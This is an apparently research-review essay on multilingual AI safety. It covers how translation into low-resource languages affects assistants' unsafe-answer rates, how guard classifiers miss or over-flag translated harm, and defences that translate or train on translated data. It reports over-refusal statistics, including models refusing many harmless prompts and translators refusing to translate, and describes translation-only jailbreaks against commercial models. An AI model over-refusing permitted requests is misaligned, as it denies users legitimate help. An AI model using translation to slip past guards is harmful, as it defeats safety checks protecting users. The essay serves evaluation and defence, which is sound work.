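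Another possibility is that prompts written in English work better in English. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the reversal also appeared on XSafety, which was built differently. This is weak evidence because XSafety's prompts are also translations.

Over-refusal is harder to dismiss. An assistant that refuses unfamiliar text more readily will look safer on a test set with no harmless prompts as controls, just as over-flagging probably raised Aegis-Defensive's score on XSafety. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless on their face, so some of the "unsafe" answers in English may have been reasonable help that the same assistant withheld in Bengali.

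Open models also differ in how translation affects them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that Olmo and two Apertus models failed more often after translation in nearly every language, while Llama was most vulnerable in English. It also paired harmful prompts with harmless counterparts, and one strongly refusing model rejected 32% to 45% of the harmless ones. A model with a low rate of harmful answers can therefore also refuse many harmless requests from ordinary users.

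Even if the assistant gives harmful answers less often in a low-resource language than in English, the whole product may still be less safe in that language. If we replace the assistant's hypothetical rates with Grok's measured ones, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.22 × 0.1 = 0.0022 in English and about 0.4 × 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.022 in a low-resource language. The chance is still ten times higher in the low-resource language because each guard misses four times as much.

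### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

The chance of a usable harmful answer is the least certain number in the calculation because it depends heavily on the scorer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored answers to translated prompts in 150 cases, 50 requests on each of three models. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successful attacks, a fine-tuned scorer counted 62.7%, and the strictest of the three counted 2.7%. With the same guards, the estimated chance of harm would vary up to 36-fold depending on the scorer.

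Many of the disputed answers were useless. Of 50 answers from the model Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model treated the prompt as a translation task. These answers contained no refusal, but they also gave the user no new information.

Smaller models often fail to understand the request. In 2026, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested this by asking models to summarise each harmful goal in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals from English prompts but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Their average rate of harmful answers also fell, from 64.3% to 52.7%. This is not clear evidence of better safety, because the share of harmless answers that were real refusals dropped from 70.1% in English to between 23.3% and 60.8% in the six other languages.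 In larger models, refusal remained the most common kind of harmless answer in every language.

*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found a similar pattern. Switching from English did not consistently produce more harmful answers, but it sharply increased "deflection", meaning answers that neither refuse nor help. Failure to understand the prompt gives some protection in these cases, but it is a poor safeguard for an operator to rely on, because a newer assistant that understands the language better will lose that protection, and its refusals may not have improved as much.

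Some studies use a guard as the scorer, which mixes up two of the layers. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard 3 labelled an open model's answers, marking none of 75 as unsafe in English and 35 of 375 across five other languages. Some of the 35 may be false alarms, and the guard may have missed other harmful answers. The paper acknowledges that its results cannot separate such errors from the effects of translation, and that its highest rate is based on six answers that no speaker of the language checked.

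### How bad translation distorts a test

Poor translation can exaggerate the drop in detection in two ways. A garbled prompt may get past a guard because nobody could recognise the harm in it, but the assistant can't do much with it either, so the test counts a miss that leads to no harm. A fluent mistranslation may instead remove the harm but leave the "harmful" label in place, so the test counts a correct pass as a miss.

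For an assistant, the errors can shift the measured rate of harmful answers in either direction. Garbled prompts lower it, which makes the assistant look safer. Softened prompts get more cooperation, which a grader may mark as unsafe.

Even MultiJail, which used native-speaking translators, has such errors. For the Stanford study, native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of MultiJail's translations. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, 11% in all. In one Bengali prompt, a phrase about stealing a car had become one about warming it up, and in another, illegal drugs had become medicine. Both prompts were among those with the largest language gaps, meaning that models had seemed unusually unsafe on them.

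Across the whole dataset, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. That figure relies on automatic quality scores, which correlated only weakly with native speakers' ratings (averaging 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese), so a stronger relationship could easily have gone undetected. The native speakers' ratings also showed almost no overall relationship with τ, but the few translations they rated worst had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones. Bad translations seem to be uncommon in MultiJail but to matter a good deal where they occur. Test sets that rely on unchecked machine translation probably contain more of them, and the same errors can affect a defence that translates live traffic before classifying it.

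A back-translation check would catch many of these errors but not all mismatches between languages. The native speakers also looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and very large gaps. In 12, they found a concept foreign to the culture or a request that sounded less threatening in the new language.

### Whether plain translation still weakens commercial models

Two studies disagree about whether translation alone still gets unsafe answers from current assistants. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that it is now mostly ineffective against commercial models. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, found that it still often works on widely used models.

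The results differ partly because the papers measure different things. Marx and Dunaiski report the share of all answers in each language that were harmful. Migone counts only prompts that a model answered safely in English and reports how often the same model failed on the translation, with averages from 21.9% to 44.4%. This rate can be high even when language makes no difference. A model that gives unsafe answers at random to 20% of prompts in every language will fail on 20% of the translations of prompts it handled safely in English, although it is no worse in those languages. The measure also can't show that a model is safer in another language than in English, because it leaves out every prompt that failed in English.

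The choice of measure probably doesn't account for everything. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of Migone's evaluation. It reports that the rate of unsafe answers was less than 6 percentage points higher in low-resource languages than in English for some models, and 20 to 25 points higher for the most affected. Those figures are smaller than Migone's, but a 20-point rise is still serious.

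The scoring differed too. Marx and Dunaiski labelled answers by hand and had a separate category for nonsense and irrelevant replies. They found that language clearly affected how many answers fell into that category but had no statistically significant effect on how many were harmful. Welo Data used an automatic grader with only two labels, so every useless answer had to be marked either safe or unsafe.

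Translation quality could also contribute to the difference between the two results. Marx and Dunaiski kept only prompts whose translations scored well above average on three automatic measures, which left 47 from MultiJail. An assistant is more likely to recognise the harm in a clearly translated prompt and refuse. The filter may also have favoured short, blunt requests that are easy to refuse in any language. With only 47 prompts, the study can't rule out a modest gap between English and the other languages, especially as every model's lowest rate of harmful answers was in English.

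Migone covers 78 low-resource languages, and translation quality must vary widely among them. Migone acknowledges that degenerate translations may partly explain why some language families look worse than others, but the differences between models in this pattern persisted under every control. However, nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone selected the English-safe prompts differently.

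A third test is closer to Marx and Dunaiski's result. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the MultiJail experiment on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, and found that the gap between high- and low-resource languages had largely closed for the leading models. MultiJail's low tier has only three languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, all with tens of millions of speakers. Developers could have closed the gap for these three without closing it for many of Migone's 78 languages.

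## X-Guard: translating into English before classifying

A translate-then-classify defence translates text into English before a guard classifies it, which could in principle let one good English guard serve speakers of every language the translator covers. X-Guard, released in April 2025, applies this approach to 132 languages. It labelled 97.20% of English test items correctly but averaged only 70.38% accuracy across the 132 languages.

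### How X-Guard works

X-Guard processes a message in three steps. Software first detects the language and splits mixed-language messages into segments. A translation model then translates the text into English. Finally, an English classifier with 3 billion parameters writes a short explanation, labels the translated text safe or unsafe, and lists any categories of harm.

In one of the developers' examples, a user asks in Nepali for help making an illegal drug. The translation is accurate, and the classifier labels it unsafe. In another, the translator turns a Maithili message about burning down a local government office into a passage about the Gaza Strip and damage to a building's foundations. The classifier still flags the passage because it describes some destruction, but categorizes it as criminal planning, whereas it categorizes an almost accurate translation of the Persian version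 as violence.

The translator is a modified version of mBART-50, an open model from 2020 that covered English and 49 of X-Guard's languages. The developers fine-tuned it on harmful and harmless text from safety datasets and added the other 83 languages. The harmful text mattered because the ordinary documents used to train translators contain few threats, slurs or requests for drugs. A translator trained on little such text may replace harmful words with more common, usually more innocent ones, and a single word can determine whether a guard flags a message.

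The developers measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same for runs of two, three and four words. B is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. For the languages new to mBART-50, fine-tuning raised the average score from 3.62 to 19.07, a large improvement. However, a score of 19 usually indicates a rough translation.

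BLEU can also miss the errors that matter most for a guard. Suppose the reference is "The man said he would hurt his brother when he got home", and the translation differs only in having "help" instead of "hurt". It matches 11 of 12 words, 9 of 11 word pairs, 7 of 10 triples and 5 of 9 four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is 73, even though the threat is gone. Conversely, a clumsy paraphrase that kept the threat could score close to zero.

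The developers also published the change in BLEU for each language. Bengali gained 59 points, Zulu 39 and Scots Gaelic only 2, while Latvian lost 8. These figures are a weak basis for ranking languages because they seem to come from very little text and don't match the overall results. The same charts report the number of edits needed per word of the reference translation, and every change in that measure is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests that the reference had only about 150 words. The charts also show an average gain of about 26 BLEU points for the new languages, compared with 15 in the overall results.

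### How many translations were usable

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often the translator failed. Suppose a share p of the translations are good enough for the classifier to do as well as it does in English, and the rest leave it guessing, with an accuracy of 50%. Then:

0.972p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.704

This gives p = 0.204 ÷ 0.472, or about 0.43, so fewer than half of the translations would have been usable. The same calculation for individual languages gives the last column of this table.

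| Language | Covered by the original mBART-50 | Accuracy | Estimated share of usable translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Yes | 85.0% | 74% |
| Thai | Yes | 81.0% | 66% |
| Bengali | Yes | 74.8% | 53% |
| French | Yes | 70.4% | 43% |
| Zulu | No | 70.2% | 43% |
| Scots Gaelic | No | 62.1% | 26% |
| Hausa | No | 57.9% | 17% |
| Yiddish | No | 50.6% | 1% |

The estimate assumes, among other things, that the classifier guesses at random when a translation fails. If it gave every failed translation the same label, its accuracy on them would depend on the mix of safe and unsafe items. The published precision and F1 scores imply a split of roughly 45 to 55, which would put p between 36% and 49%. Translation quality also varies by degree, and the Maithili example shows that even a very bad translation can get the right label. If the classifier labeled 60% of the failed translations correctly,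 p would fall to 28%.

The calculation also assumes that the multilingual test would have been as easy as the English one with perfect translations. If accuracy on perfect translations were only 90%, p would be about 51%. The estimate therefore suggests that translation often failed, but it doesn't reliably measure how often.

X-Guard's average accuracy was 76.4% in the 49 languages that mBART-50 already covered and 66.9% in the 83 new ones. Scarcity of text can't fully explain the differences between languages, because X-Guard was no more accurate in French than in Zulu, and less accurate in Spanish (70.8%) than in Swahili (72.4%). Other translators handle French and Spanish well, so X-Guard's translator was probably part of the problem.

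Accuracy also doesn't show how much harmful content X-Guard missed. The developers report recall for each language, but it always equals accuracy, as it does when recall is averaged over safe and unsafe items in proportion to their numbers. For Scots Gaelic, the published scores fit a guard that correctly labelled about 75% of the smaller class and 52% of the larger one. The scores don't show which class was harmful, so X-Guard could have missed about 25% or about 48% of the harmful items.

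The developers compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B in the languages that Meta's guard supports. X-Guard seems to have done better in Hindi and Thai and worse in French, which fits its results in the table. The two guards differ in their training data and definitions of harm as well as in how they handle language, so X-Guard's lead in Hindi could come from a classifier better suited to the test, and its weaker result in French could come from a poor translator.

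### Measuring what translation restores

To judge the defence itself, a tester needs to know how much of the lost detection translation restores:

recovered share = (recall after translation − recall before translation) ÷ (English recall − recall before translation)

Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts in English, 60% of the same prompts in another language, and 81% once software has translated them into English. Translation restores 21 of the 30 lost percentage points, so the recovered share is 70%. The share is negative if translation makes detection worse.

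The formula needs the same guard and the same items in all three conditions. The recovered share needs to be reported with the false-positive rate, because over-flagging would inflate it. It is also unreliable when the original loss is small. Llama Guard 3 lost about 5 points of recall on MultiJail, so a 2-point error in its recall after translation would move the recovered share by 40 percentage points.

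X-Guard's results can't be used to calculate how much of the lost performance translation recovers, because the developers ran the English classifier on English and translated text but not on the originals. Translation would have helped considerably if the classifier had scored 60% on the originals, but would have lowered its score if it had scored 75%. A study in which Urdu text was judged both directly and in English translation comes closer to the comparison needed.

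Unlike X-Guard, *AfriGuard* compares guards on prompts in ten African languages, including Zulu, and on their English counterparts, but it has no translation front end. Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53.1 or lower, where random labelling would score about 50. Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harm in the African languages, while the other guards tended to over-flag. A guard that over-flags may have lost almost no recall compared with English, so translation would mainly reduce its false alarms.

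Translation seems to have plenty of room to improve how well guards detect unsafe Bengali prompts. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested three guards on 1,351 unsafe prompts in Bengali script. Llama Guard 3 missed 57.3%, PolyGuard 32.7%, and IndicGuard, which covers ten Indian languages, 30.3%. But 314 of the 1,351 prompts are insults or other offensive remarks that don't ask for help with anything harmful. A guard might pass many of these in English too, in which case translating them wouldn't help.

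Recovery is also unmeasured for guards that judge an AI agent's actions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested no mitigation, but they name translating the request first as a candidate for reducing over-blocking. Their results give some reason to try it, because several guards changed their verdicts most often when the agent's notes restated the request in English while the request itself was in another language. Translation would remove that mismatch. But a translation error in a single request could affect many verdicts. One translated Turkish instruction raised the share of steps that the guard TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

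### Newer translators

The broadest recent evidence comes from toxicity classifiers, which judge whether text is abusive and are usually much smaller than guards. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta, tested translation with four main systems on human-written text in 17 languages. The best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUC than the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages. These direct classifiers had not been trained on data from the same source as the test data. Against classifiers that had been, translation won in only three of seven languages.

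Choosing the best combination for each language favours translation, because translation offers more combinations to choose from. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the team used the same multilingual classifier on the original text and the translation. This is good evidence that translation can help a classifier. It doesn't show what share of the lost detection translation recovers, because the posts have no English originals to measure the loss against.

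Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translations, so the Meta team warns that it could widen the gap between well-resourced and low-resource languages while raising average performance. This part of the study used different classifiers for the direct and translated text, so their relative strengths in each language also affected the result.

A test with a larger language model was more encouraging for low-resource languages. The team prompted Llama 3.1 8B to label text as toxic or harmless, either directly or after the model had translated it into English. Translating first gave higher accuracy in six of seven low-resource languages. This test is closer to how a guard works, since Meta built Llama Guard 3 8B from the same base model, but a guard's safety training could change the result. In the same languages, a small English toxicity classifier usually did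 better on the translations than Llama did.

Translators have also improved since mBART-50, but not equally. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested current models by translating text through sequences of languages and back into the original. On a 100-point quality scale, Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 91.0 for high-resource sequences and 75.4 for African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Errors can accumulate along a sequence, so a single translation into English may be better than these scores suggest. Still, an operator who chose a translator for its performance in German or Chinese could get one that is very poor at Zulu.

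### The costs of the defence

A translator adds a second place where detection can fail. Let t be the share of harmful messages whose harm survives translation, r the guard's recall in English, and g the share of the remaining messages that it flags anyway. Then:

recall after translation = t × r + (1 − t) × g

With r = 0.9 and g = 0.1, preserving the harm in 80% of messages gives a recall of 0.74. If the guard caught 60% of harmful messages without translation, the recovered share is only 0.14 ÷ 0.30, or 47%. Translation improves this guard's recall only if it preserves the harm in more than 62.5% of messages. For a guard that catches 80% without translation, that threshold rises to 87.5%. A weak guard therefore has more to gain from translation than a strong multilingual one, and an operator may want to translate only selected languages.

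Translation also takes time. X-Guard's classifier can't start until the translator has finished, and it writes an explanation before it gives a label. The delay is a particular problem for output guards that check an answer as it appears. Languages order words differently, so a translator may need a whole sentence before it can produce reliable English. The product must then hold back the sentence or show it to the user unchecked.

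X-Guard's language detector can misidentify a language before translation begins. In a mixed-language example from X-Guard's developers, it labelled what appears to be Maithili as Hindi, a related language in the same script. The translator then merged two harmless questions, one about accuracy and helpfulness and the other about transport, into a single false statement. X-Guard still caught the harmful question elsewhere in the message, but prompts that mix languages give the detector more chances to make mistakes.

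Romanised text poses a similar problem. When Kabir and colleagues converted the Bengali prompts to Latin letters, PolyGuard's miss rate rose from 32.7% to 60.4% and IndicGuard's from 30.3% to 62.9%. A translation front end could help only if its language detector recognised romanised Bengali and its translator could handle it. The conversion was automatic, so the results may not hold for Bengali that people romanise themselves.

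Language models used as translators may refuse to translate the text that a guard needs to judge. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that they often refuse unsafe content, whereas Google's conventional translation service typically translates it. That project therefore used Google's service for every item a guard had marked unsafe. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a study of translating online posts, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of requests on two datasets. It refused more often when instructed to preserve profanity.

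Fine-tuning can reduce these refusals. *Translate, then Detect* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples, which lowered its refusal rate in every language tested. In a hand-checked sample, the fine-tuned model translated every message that the original had seemed to refuse, though not necessarily well. Toxicity detection improved in 11 of 17 languages, mostly better-resourced ones, but fine-tuning sometimes hurt detection in low-resource languages.

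A translator's refusal can warn the operator if the system recognises it. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a Swahili refusal that passed through with a harmless label because an English keyword filter missed it. *HaloGuard 1.0* then replaced the filter with a comparison between the meaning of each output and known refusals, which clearly separated refusals from other outputs. A live system could flag any message the translator refuses, though this would also block harmless messages refused by mistake.

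Softened translations are harder to catch because they look like ordinary English. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a second model that compares each harmful English prompt with its translation and rejects translations that have lost the original intent. In a test on Amharic, this model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. Those translations were made from English to produce training data. A live defence translates into English instead, but its checker would also have to understand Amharic. If that checker made similar mistakes, the operator would have to ignore its warnings or send almost every Amharic message to human reviewers.

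## Urdu text judged directly and in English translation

A tester can isolate the effect of translation by having the same model judge the same text twice, once as written and once in English. X-Guard's developers did not run that comparison, but *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) reports one for social media posts in Urdu. Urdu has 246 million speakers, yet Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service that covers 18 other languages, does not support it. The paper's results show that translation often changes the verdict, but not how often it corrects a wrong one.

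GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B acted as moderators. All five are general-purpose models, not guards, and all now have newer successors. Each model labelled a post "hate", "offensive" or "normal", following a short English instruction. It was also told to translate the post into English without softening it, and it then labelled its own translation. Each model judged about 4,550 posts from five datasets. Three are in Nastaliq, the usual script for Urdu. The other two, which hold about two fifths of the posts, contain Urdu typed in Latin letters, and one of them also mixes in English.

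### What the two measures count

Label instability is the share of posts that get a different label in translation. The "missed-in-Urdu" rate is the share that a model labels hate or offensive in English but normal in the original Urdu. The last column of this table is the missed-in-Urdu rate divided by label instability.

| Model | Label instability | Missed in Urdu | Share of label changes that were "missed in Urdu" |
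|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 31% |

The missed-in-Urdu rate is a percentage of all posts, including harmless ones, whereas a miss rate is usually a percentage of harmful posts only. A model with a missed-in-Urdu rate of 4.3% could therefore have missed far more than 4.3% of the harmful posts.

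At least two thirds of each model's label changes were of other kinds. Some posts moved between hate and offensive, which makes no difference to an operator who blocks both. Others went from hate or offensive in the original to normal in English, so an operator who judged only the translation would lose those flags. Kara-Isitt and colleagues give no figures for these changes to normal, but they report that Llama and Qwen showed more of them than the three larger models.

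They attribute the missed posts to safety behaviour that depends on the script rather than to poor comprehension. The experiment can't separate that from ordinary noise, since some labels would probably change after any rewording. The English control posts showed no instability, but only because nobody had translated or reworded them. Paraphrasing them would have given a useful baseline, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger's spacing changes did for agent guards.

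Every model was most stable on the two datasets in Latin letters. This may be because romanised Urdu shares more vocabulary and word fragments with English, but the posts also differ from those in Nastaliq. A model can also be stable without being accurate. One that labelled every romanised post normal in both the original and the translation would be perfectly stable, and Sabadin and colleagues found that guards performed close to chance on hate speech in romanised Hindi.

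### Changing the translator

Each model did its own translation, so a bad translation could be mistaken for inconsistent moderation. Kara-Isitt and colleagues checked this on 125 posts, using Google Translate and a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's open translation model. The table shows label instability with each translator.

| Model | Own translation | Google Translate | NLLB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
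| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 12.0% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 15.2% | 24.0% |

With Google Translate, the results stayed within three posts of the originals. NLLB-200 changed many more labels for every model, probably because its Urdu translations were worse. Kara-Isitt and colleagues conclude that self-translation did not substantially inflate their estimates, which is reasonable for the three models they retested. They could not retest Llama or Qwen because they no longer had access to the services they had used to run them. Those two were the least stable and, as small models, may also have been the worst translators.

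Replacing one outside translator with the other changed the labels of 13.6% to 23.2% of posts, depending on the model. This was at least as many as changed when switching from the Urdu text to Google's English translation. There is therefore no single English version of a post against which to judge the label given to the Urdu text.

A translator can change more labels without exposing more harm. With NLLB-200, Claude's label changes doubled from 12 posts to 24, but its missed-in-Urdu posts fell from four to two. Nearly all of the additional changes must have been lost flags or moves between hate and offensive. For GPT-4o, the missed-in-Urdu count rose from four to seven. These numbers are tiny, but an operator should test a translator together with the guard that will classify its output. *Translate, then Detect* also found that the benefit of translation depended more on language resources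 and translation quality when NLLB was the translator than when a language model was.

### False alarms and lost flags

The missed-in-Urdu rate treats a flag on the translation as correct. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic meme in which someone complains during a lovers' quarrel. Arabic speakers would take the complaint as harmless exaggeration, but its literal translation is "You made me hate girls", which a model flagged as hate speech. If a classifier passed a similar post in the Urdu datasets but flagged its translation, the post would count as "missed in Urdu" even though the verdict on the original was right.

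*Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (Chan, Nguyen and Joshi, 2024) shows the opposite error. The study used GPT-3.5 to detect hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people in posts written in Italian, Chinese and a mixture of English and Tamil, and then in the model's own English translations of those posts. Unlike the Urdu study, it scored both versions against human labels. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall and the share of hateful posts in each dataset.

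| Language | Recall, original | Recall, translated | False positives, original | False positives, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 89% | 68% | 73% | 57% |
| Chinese | 74% | 66% | 15% | 17% |
| English and Tamil | 50% | 29% | 15% | 7% |

In Italian and the English-Tamil mixture, the model flagged fewer texts after translation, which lowered both recall and false alarms. In Chinese, translation raised the rates of both misses and false alarms. Chan and colleagues report that Chinese had the largest fall in agreement with the human labels, to a kappa of 0.2463. This value is probably a copying error, because the English-Tamil row has the same one and the other Chinese figures imply a kappa of about 0.50.

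Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison because the model can learn how readily to flag each kind of text. It improved F1 in all three languages, but in each, the model fine-tuned on translations still had lower precision and recall than the one fine-tuned on originals.

Native speakers traced many of the errors to slang. GPT-3.5 translated an Italian slur for gay men as "rich man", and it translated the number 9, which Tamil speakers use as a coded reference to transgender people, as a score out of ten. In another post, the translation lost a threat to hit someone with a slipper because the model read the Tamil word for "slipper" as a person's name. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably handle some of these better.

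The Urdu study also does not count posts that a model passes in both versions. Kara-Isitt and colleagues report 1,216 cases that human annotators had labelled hate but all five models labelled normal in the original. If these are distinct posts from the five Urdu datasets, GPT-4o can have flagged at most 9% of them in translation, because it flagged only about 109 posts in English that it had passed in Urdu. On the same assumption, the limit for Qwen is about 37%. Either translation would leave most of this hate undetected or many of the human labels are wrong. Nobody has reviewed the cases to find out, although one that the team looked at during a pilot was a defence of a religious minority.

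### Flagging a post if either version is flagged

An operator who doesn't trust the Urdu original or the English translation alone could run the guard on both and flag the message if the guard flags either one. This rule can't lower recall, because every harmful message the guard catches in the original is still flagged. Every false alarm on the original also remains, and the translation will usually add some.

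Take an invented guard, tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages:

| Guard's verdict | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flags both versions | 540 | 20 |
| Flags only the original | 60 | 30 |
| Flags only the translation | 210 | 60 |
| Flags neither | 190 | 890 |

When the guard judges only the Urdu originals, its recall is 60% and its false-positive rate is 5%. When it judges only the English translations, recall rises to 75% and the false-positive rate to 8%, but it misses 60 harmful messages that it caught in the original Urdu. Flagging a message when the guard flags either version gives a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 11%.

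If 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, the rule catches 210 more of them than judging the original text alone, but it also raises 5,940 more false alarms, or about 28 for each additional catch. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends a message for a further check, but much less so if a flag blocks it.

The missed-in-Urdu rate in this traffic would be 6.15%, well within the range that Kara-Isitt and colleagues measured, even though 97% of the messages counted in it would be harmless. The rate is the additional share of messages that the either-version rule would flag, correctly or not. The Urdu datasets had human labels, so the team could have divided these additional flags into correct flags and false alarms, but they published no such breakdown. Without one, readers can't tell how much of the lost recall is restored by translation.

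A fair test of the rule would also compare it with the simpler change of lowering the guard's cut-off for Urdu until it, too, produces 11% false positives. If that gave a recall of 81%, the translator and the second run of the guard would have added nothing.

### Other comparisons of original and translated text

In *Better to Ask in English*, Dey, Tarannum and colleagues (2024) gave models matching test items in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and translated only the instructions. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to identify a text's topic, and neither task involves harm. Kara-Isitt and colleagues, and Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, cite the study as evidence that translating inputs into English beats prompting in the original language, although Dey and colleagues did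 not translate the inputs.

The study does show how much a very good translation might help, which depends on the task as well as the language. With instructions written by native speakers, GPT-4 judged 86.7% of the English sentence pairs correctly but only 65.1% of the Urdu ones, so translation had plenty of room to improve the results. On topics, it scored 86.3% in English and 86.8% in Urdu, so translation could hardly have helped.

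A study of Marathi supports translation more directly. Slator's *Chain-of-Translation Prompting for Low Resource Languages* reports that models including GPT-4o did better when they translated a Marathi text into English before working on it. Hate-speech detection was one of the four tasks. The models translated and answered within a single prompt, so they could still see the Marathi while judging the English, unlike a guard that receives only the translation.

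Ghorbanpour and colleagues tried a similar prompt on hate speech in eight better-resourced languages and found no general advantage. They compared at least eleven kinds of prompt without worked examples, using four open models and two types of test. "Translate, then classify" did best in 3 of 59 combinations of model, language and test. If all the prompts were equally good, we would expect it to do best in about five. It never did best in Hindi, the closest of the eight languages to Urdu.

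Wang and colleagues make the strongest claim against translation in their meme study. They collected memes made in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish, and had seven image-and-text models label them, first with the original captions and then with captions put through Google Translate. Every model's F1 fell with the translated captions, and the team calls translation into English "systematically detrimental". Besides the Arabic false alarm, they describe Bengali sarcasm that became bland in translation and escaped detection.

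The experiment puts translation at a greater disadvantage than a text-only product would. Wang and colleagues translated the caption but not the words inside the image, so a model often had to match an English caption to a picture containing Arabic or Bengali text. Some of the loss may come from that mismatch. Memes also rely on jokes and local references more than most messages do.

Native speakers rated samples of the translations on a four-point scale for how well they preserved meaning. Bengali to English averaged 3.00, Spanish to English 2.89, and German to English a perfect 4.00. F1 reportedly fell for German too, so translation errors that the raters could detect can't fully explain the drop. But the German result is weak evidence, because most of the published error rates for that language are consistent with a test set of only about 19 memes.

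Translation looks better in *Translate, then Detect*, where it usually improved the detection of toxic posts. That study translated the whole text, whereas the meme study changed only one part of a message whose meaning also depended on the other parts. The toxicity study is therefore more relevant to ordinary written prompts, though it did not test Urdu.

### From Urdu posts to guards and harmful requests

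The only evidence on a dedicated moderation classifier in Urdu comes from *Pak3H* (2026), a benchmark of how well models serve Urdu speakers. It used Beaver-Dam-7B, a classifier trained mainly on English, to judge assistants' answers. The classifier agreed with human labels on 88% of 300 Urdu texts and 92% of their English counterparts. If that gap is typical, translating Urdu into English before classification could raise agreement by at most a few percentage points.

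However, a weak classifier can still have high agreement with human labels when most items have the same label. In the main experiment, Beaver-Dam labelled 88.7% of the Urdu answers unsafe. If the checked sample had the same mix, a classifier that called everything unsafe would have agreed with the human labels at least 77% of the time. *Pak3H* treats the small gap as proof that the classifier works across languages, but showing that would require recall and false-positive rates.

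The instability figures may not apply to guards. Guards are trained on many labelled examples, while the five models in the Urdu study had a few lines of instruction. That training could make a guard's verdicts more stable or more dependent on English wording.

Harmful requests probably lose less meaning in translation than hate speech does. Someone asking for help with a crime usually has to name the act and the object, and translators handle such words better than slurs or sarcasm. Translation can still fail on a single word, as in some of MultiJail's Bengali prompts, but under the either-version rule the guard could still flag the original.

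In languages with less text than Urdu, judging the text directly and judging an English translation are both likely to work less well, and the value of translation depends on which gets worse faster. Urdu is a fairly favourable case for translation because Google Translate seems to handle it well. The results with NLLB-200 may be a better guide for languages whose best available translator is poor.

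## HaloGuard, CultureGuard and IndicGuard: training on translated data

Developers can also translate a guard's English training examples into other languages and train the guard on the results. The guard then classifies Bengali or Zulu messages directly, so users don't wait for a translator and the harm in a message can't be lost in live translation. But an error that the translator makes repeatedly in the training data can affect the guard's verdict on every similar message, while a bad live translation affects only one verdict.

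PolyGuard's developers built most of its training data by translation. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard whose developers translated data into high-resource languages and relied on cross-lingual transfer to cover the others. HaloGuard, which Astroware released in July 2026, was trained directly on many more languages. Its developers translated English examples into 46 languages, including Bengali and isiZulu (Zulu). The dataset has about 1.26 million records, of which 37.3% are in English and 8.4%, or roughly 105,000, are in seven African languages. HaloGuard classifies only prompts and comes in two sizes, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

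### How script became a sign of harm

In an early design, HaloGuard's developers translated only the harmful examples. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the resulting guard classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty, because it had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts in English and translates only the harmful ones into Chinese. Every Chinese example in the training data is then harmful. A guard can classify all of them correctly by flagging any Chinese text, so training doesn't push it to learn what the prompts mean. If the developer also translates the harmless prompts, that rule is right on only half the Chinese examples, and the guard has to use the content.

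Translating any harmless text would weaken the script rule, but a guard could still learn a rule about vocabulary instead. If all the harmless Chinese examples were about weather and cooking, any mention of weapons or drugs would predict harm. HaloGuard's developers therefore paired each harmful topic with a harmless counterpart that keeps the subject and much of the wording but changes the intent, then translated both into every language. For example, a request to use an accelerant for arson might be paired with a question about how investigators detect accelerants after a fire.

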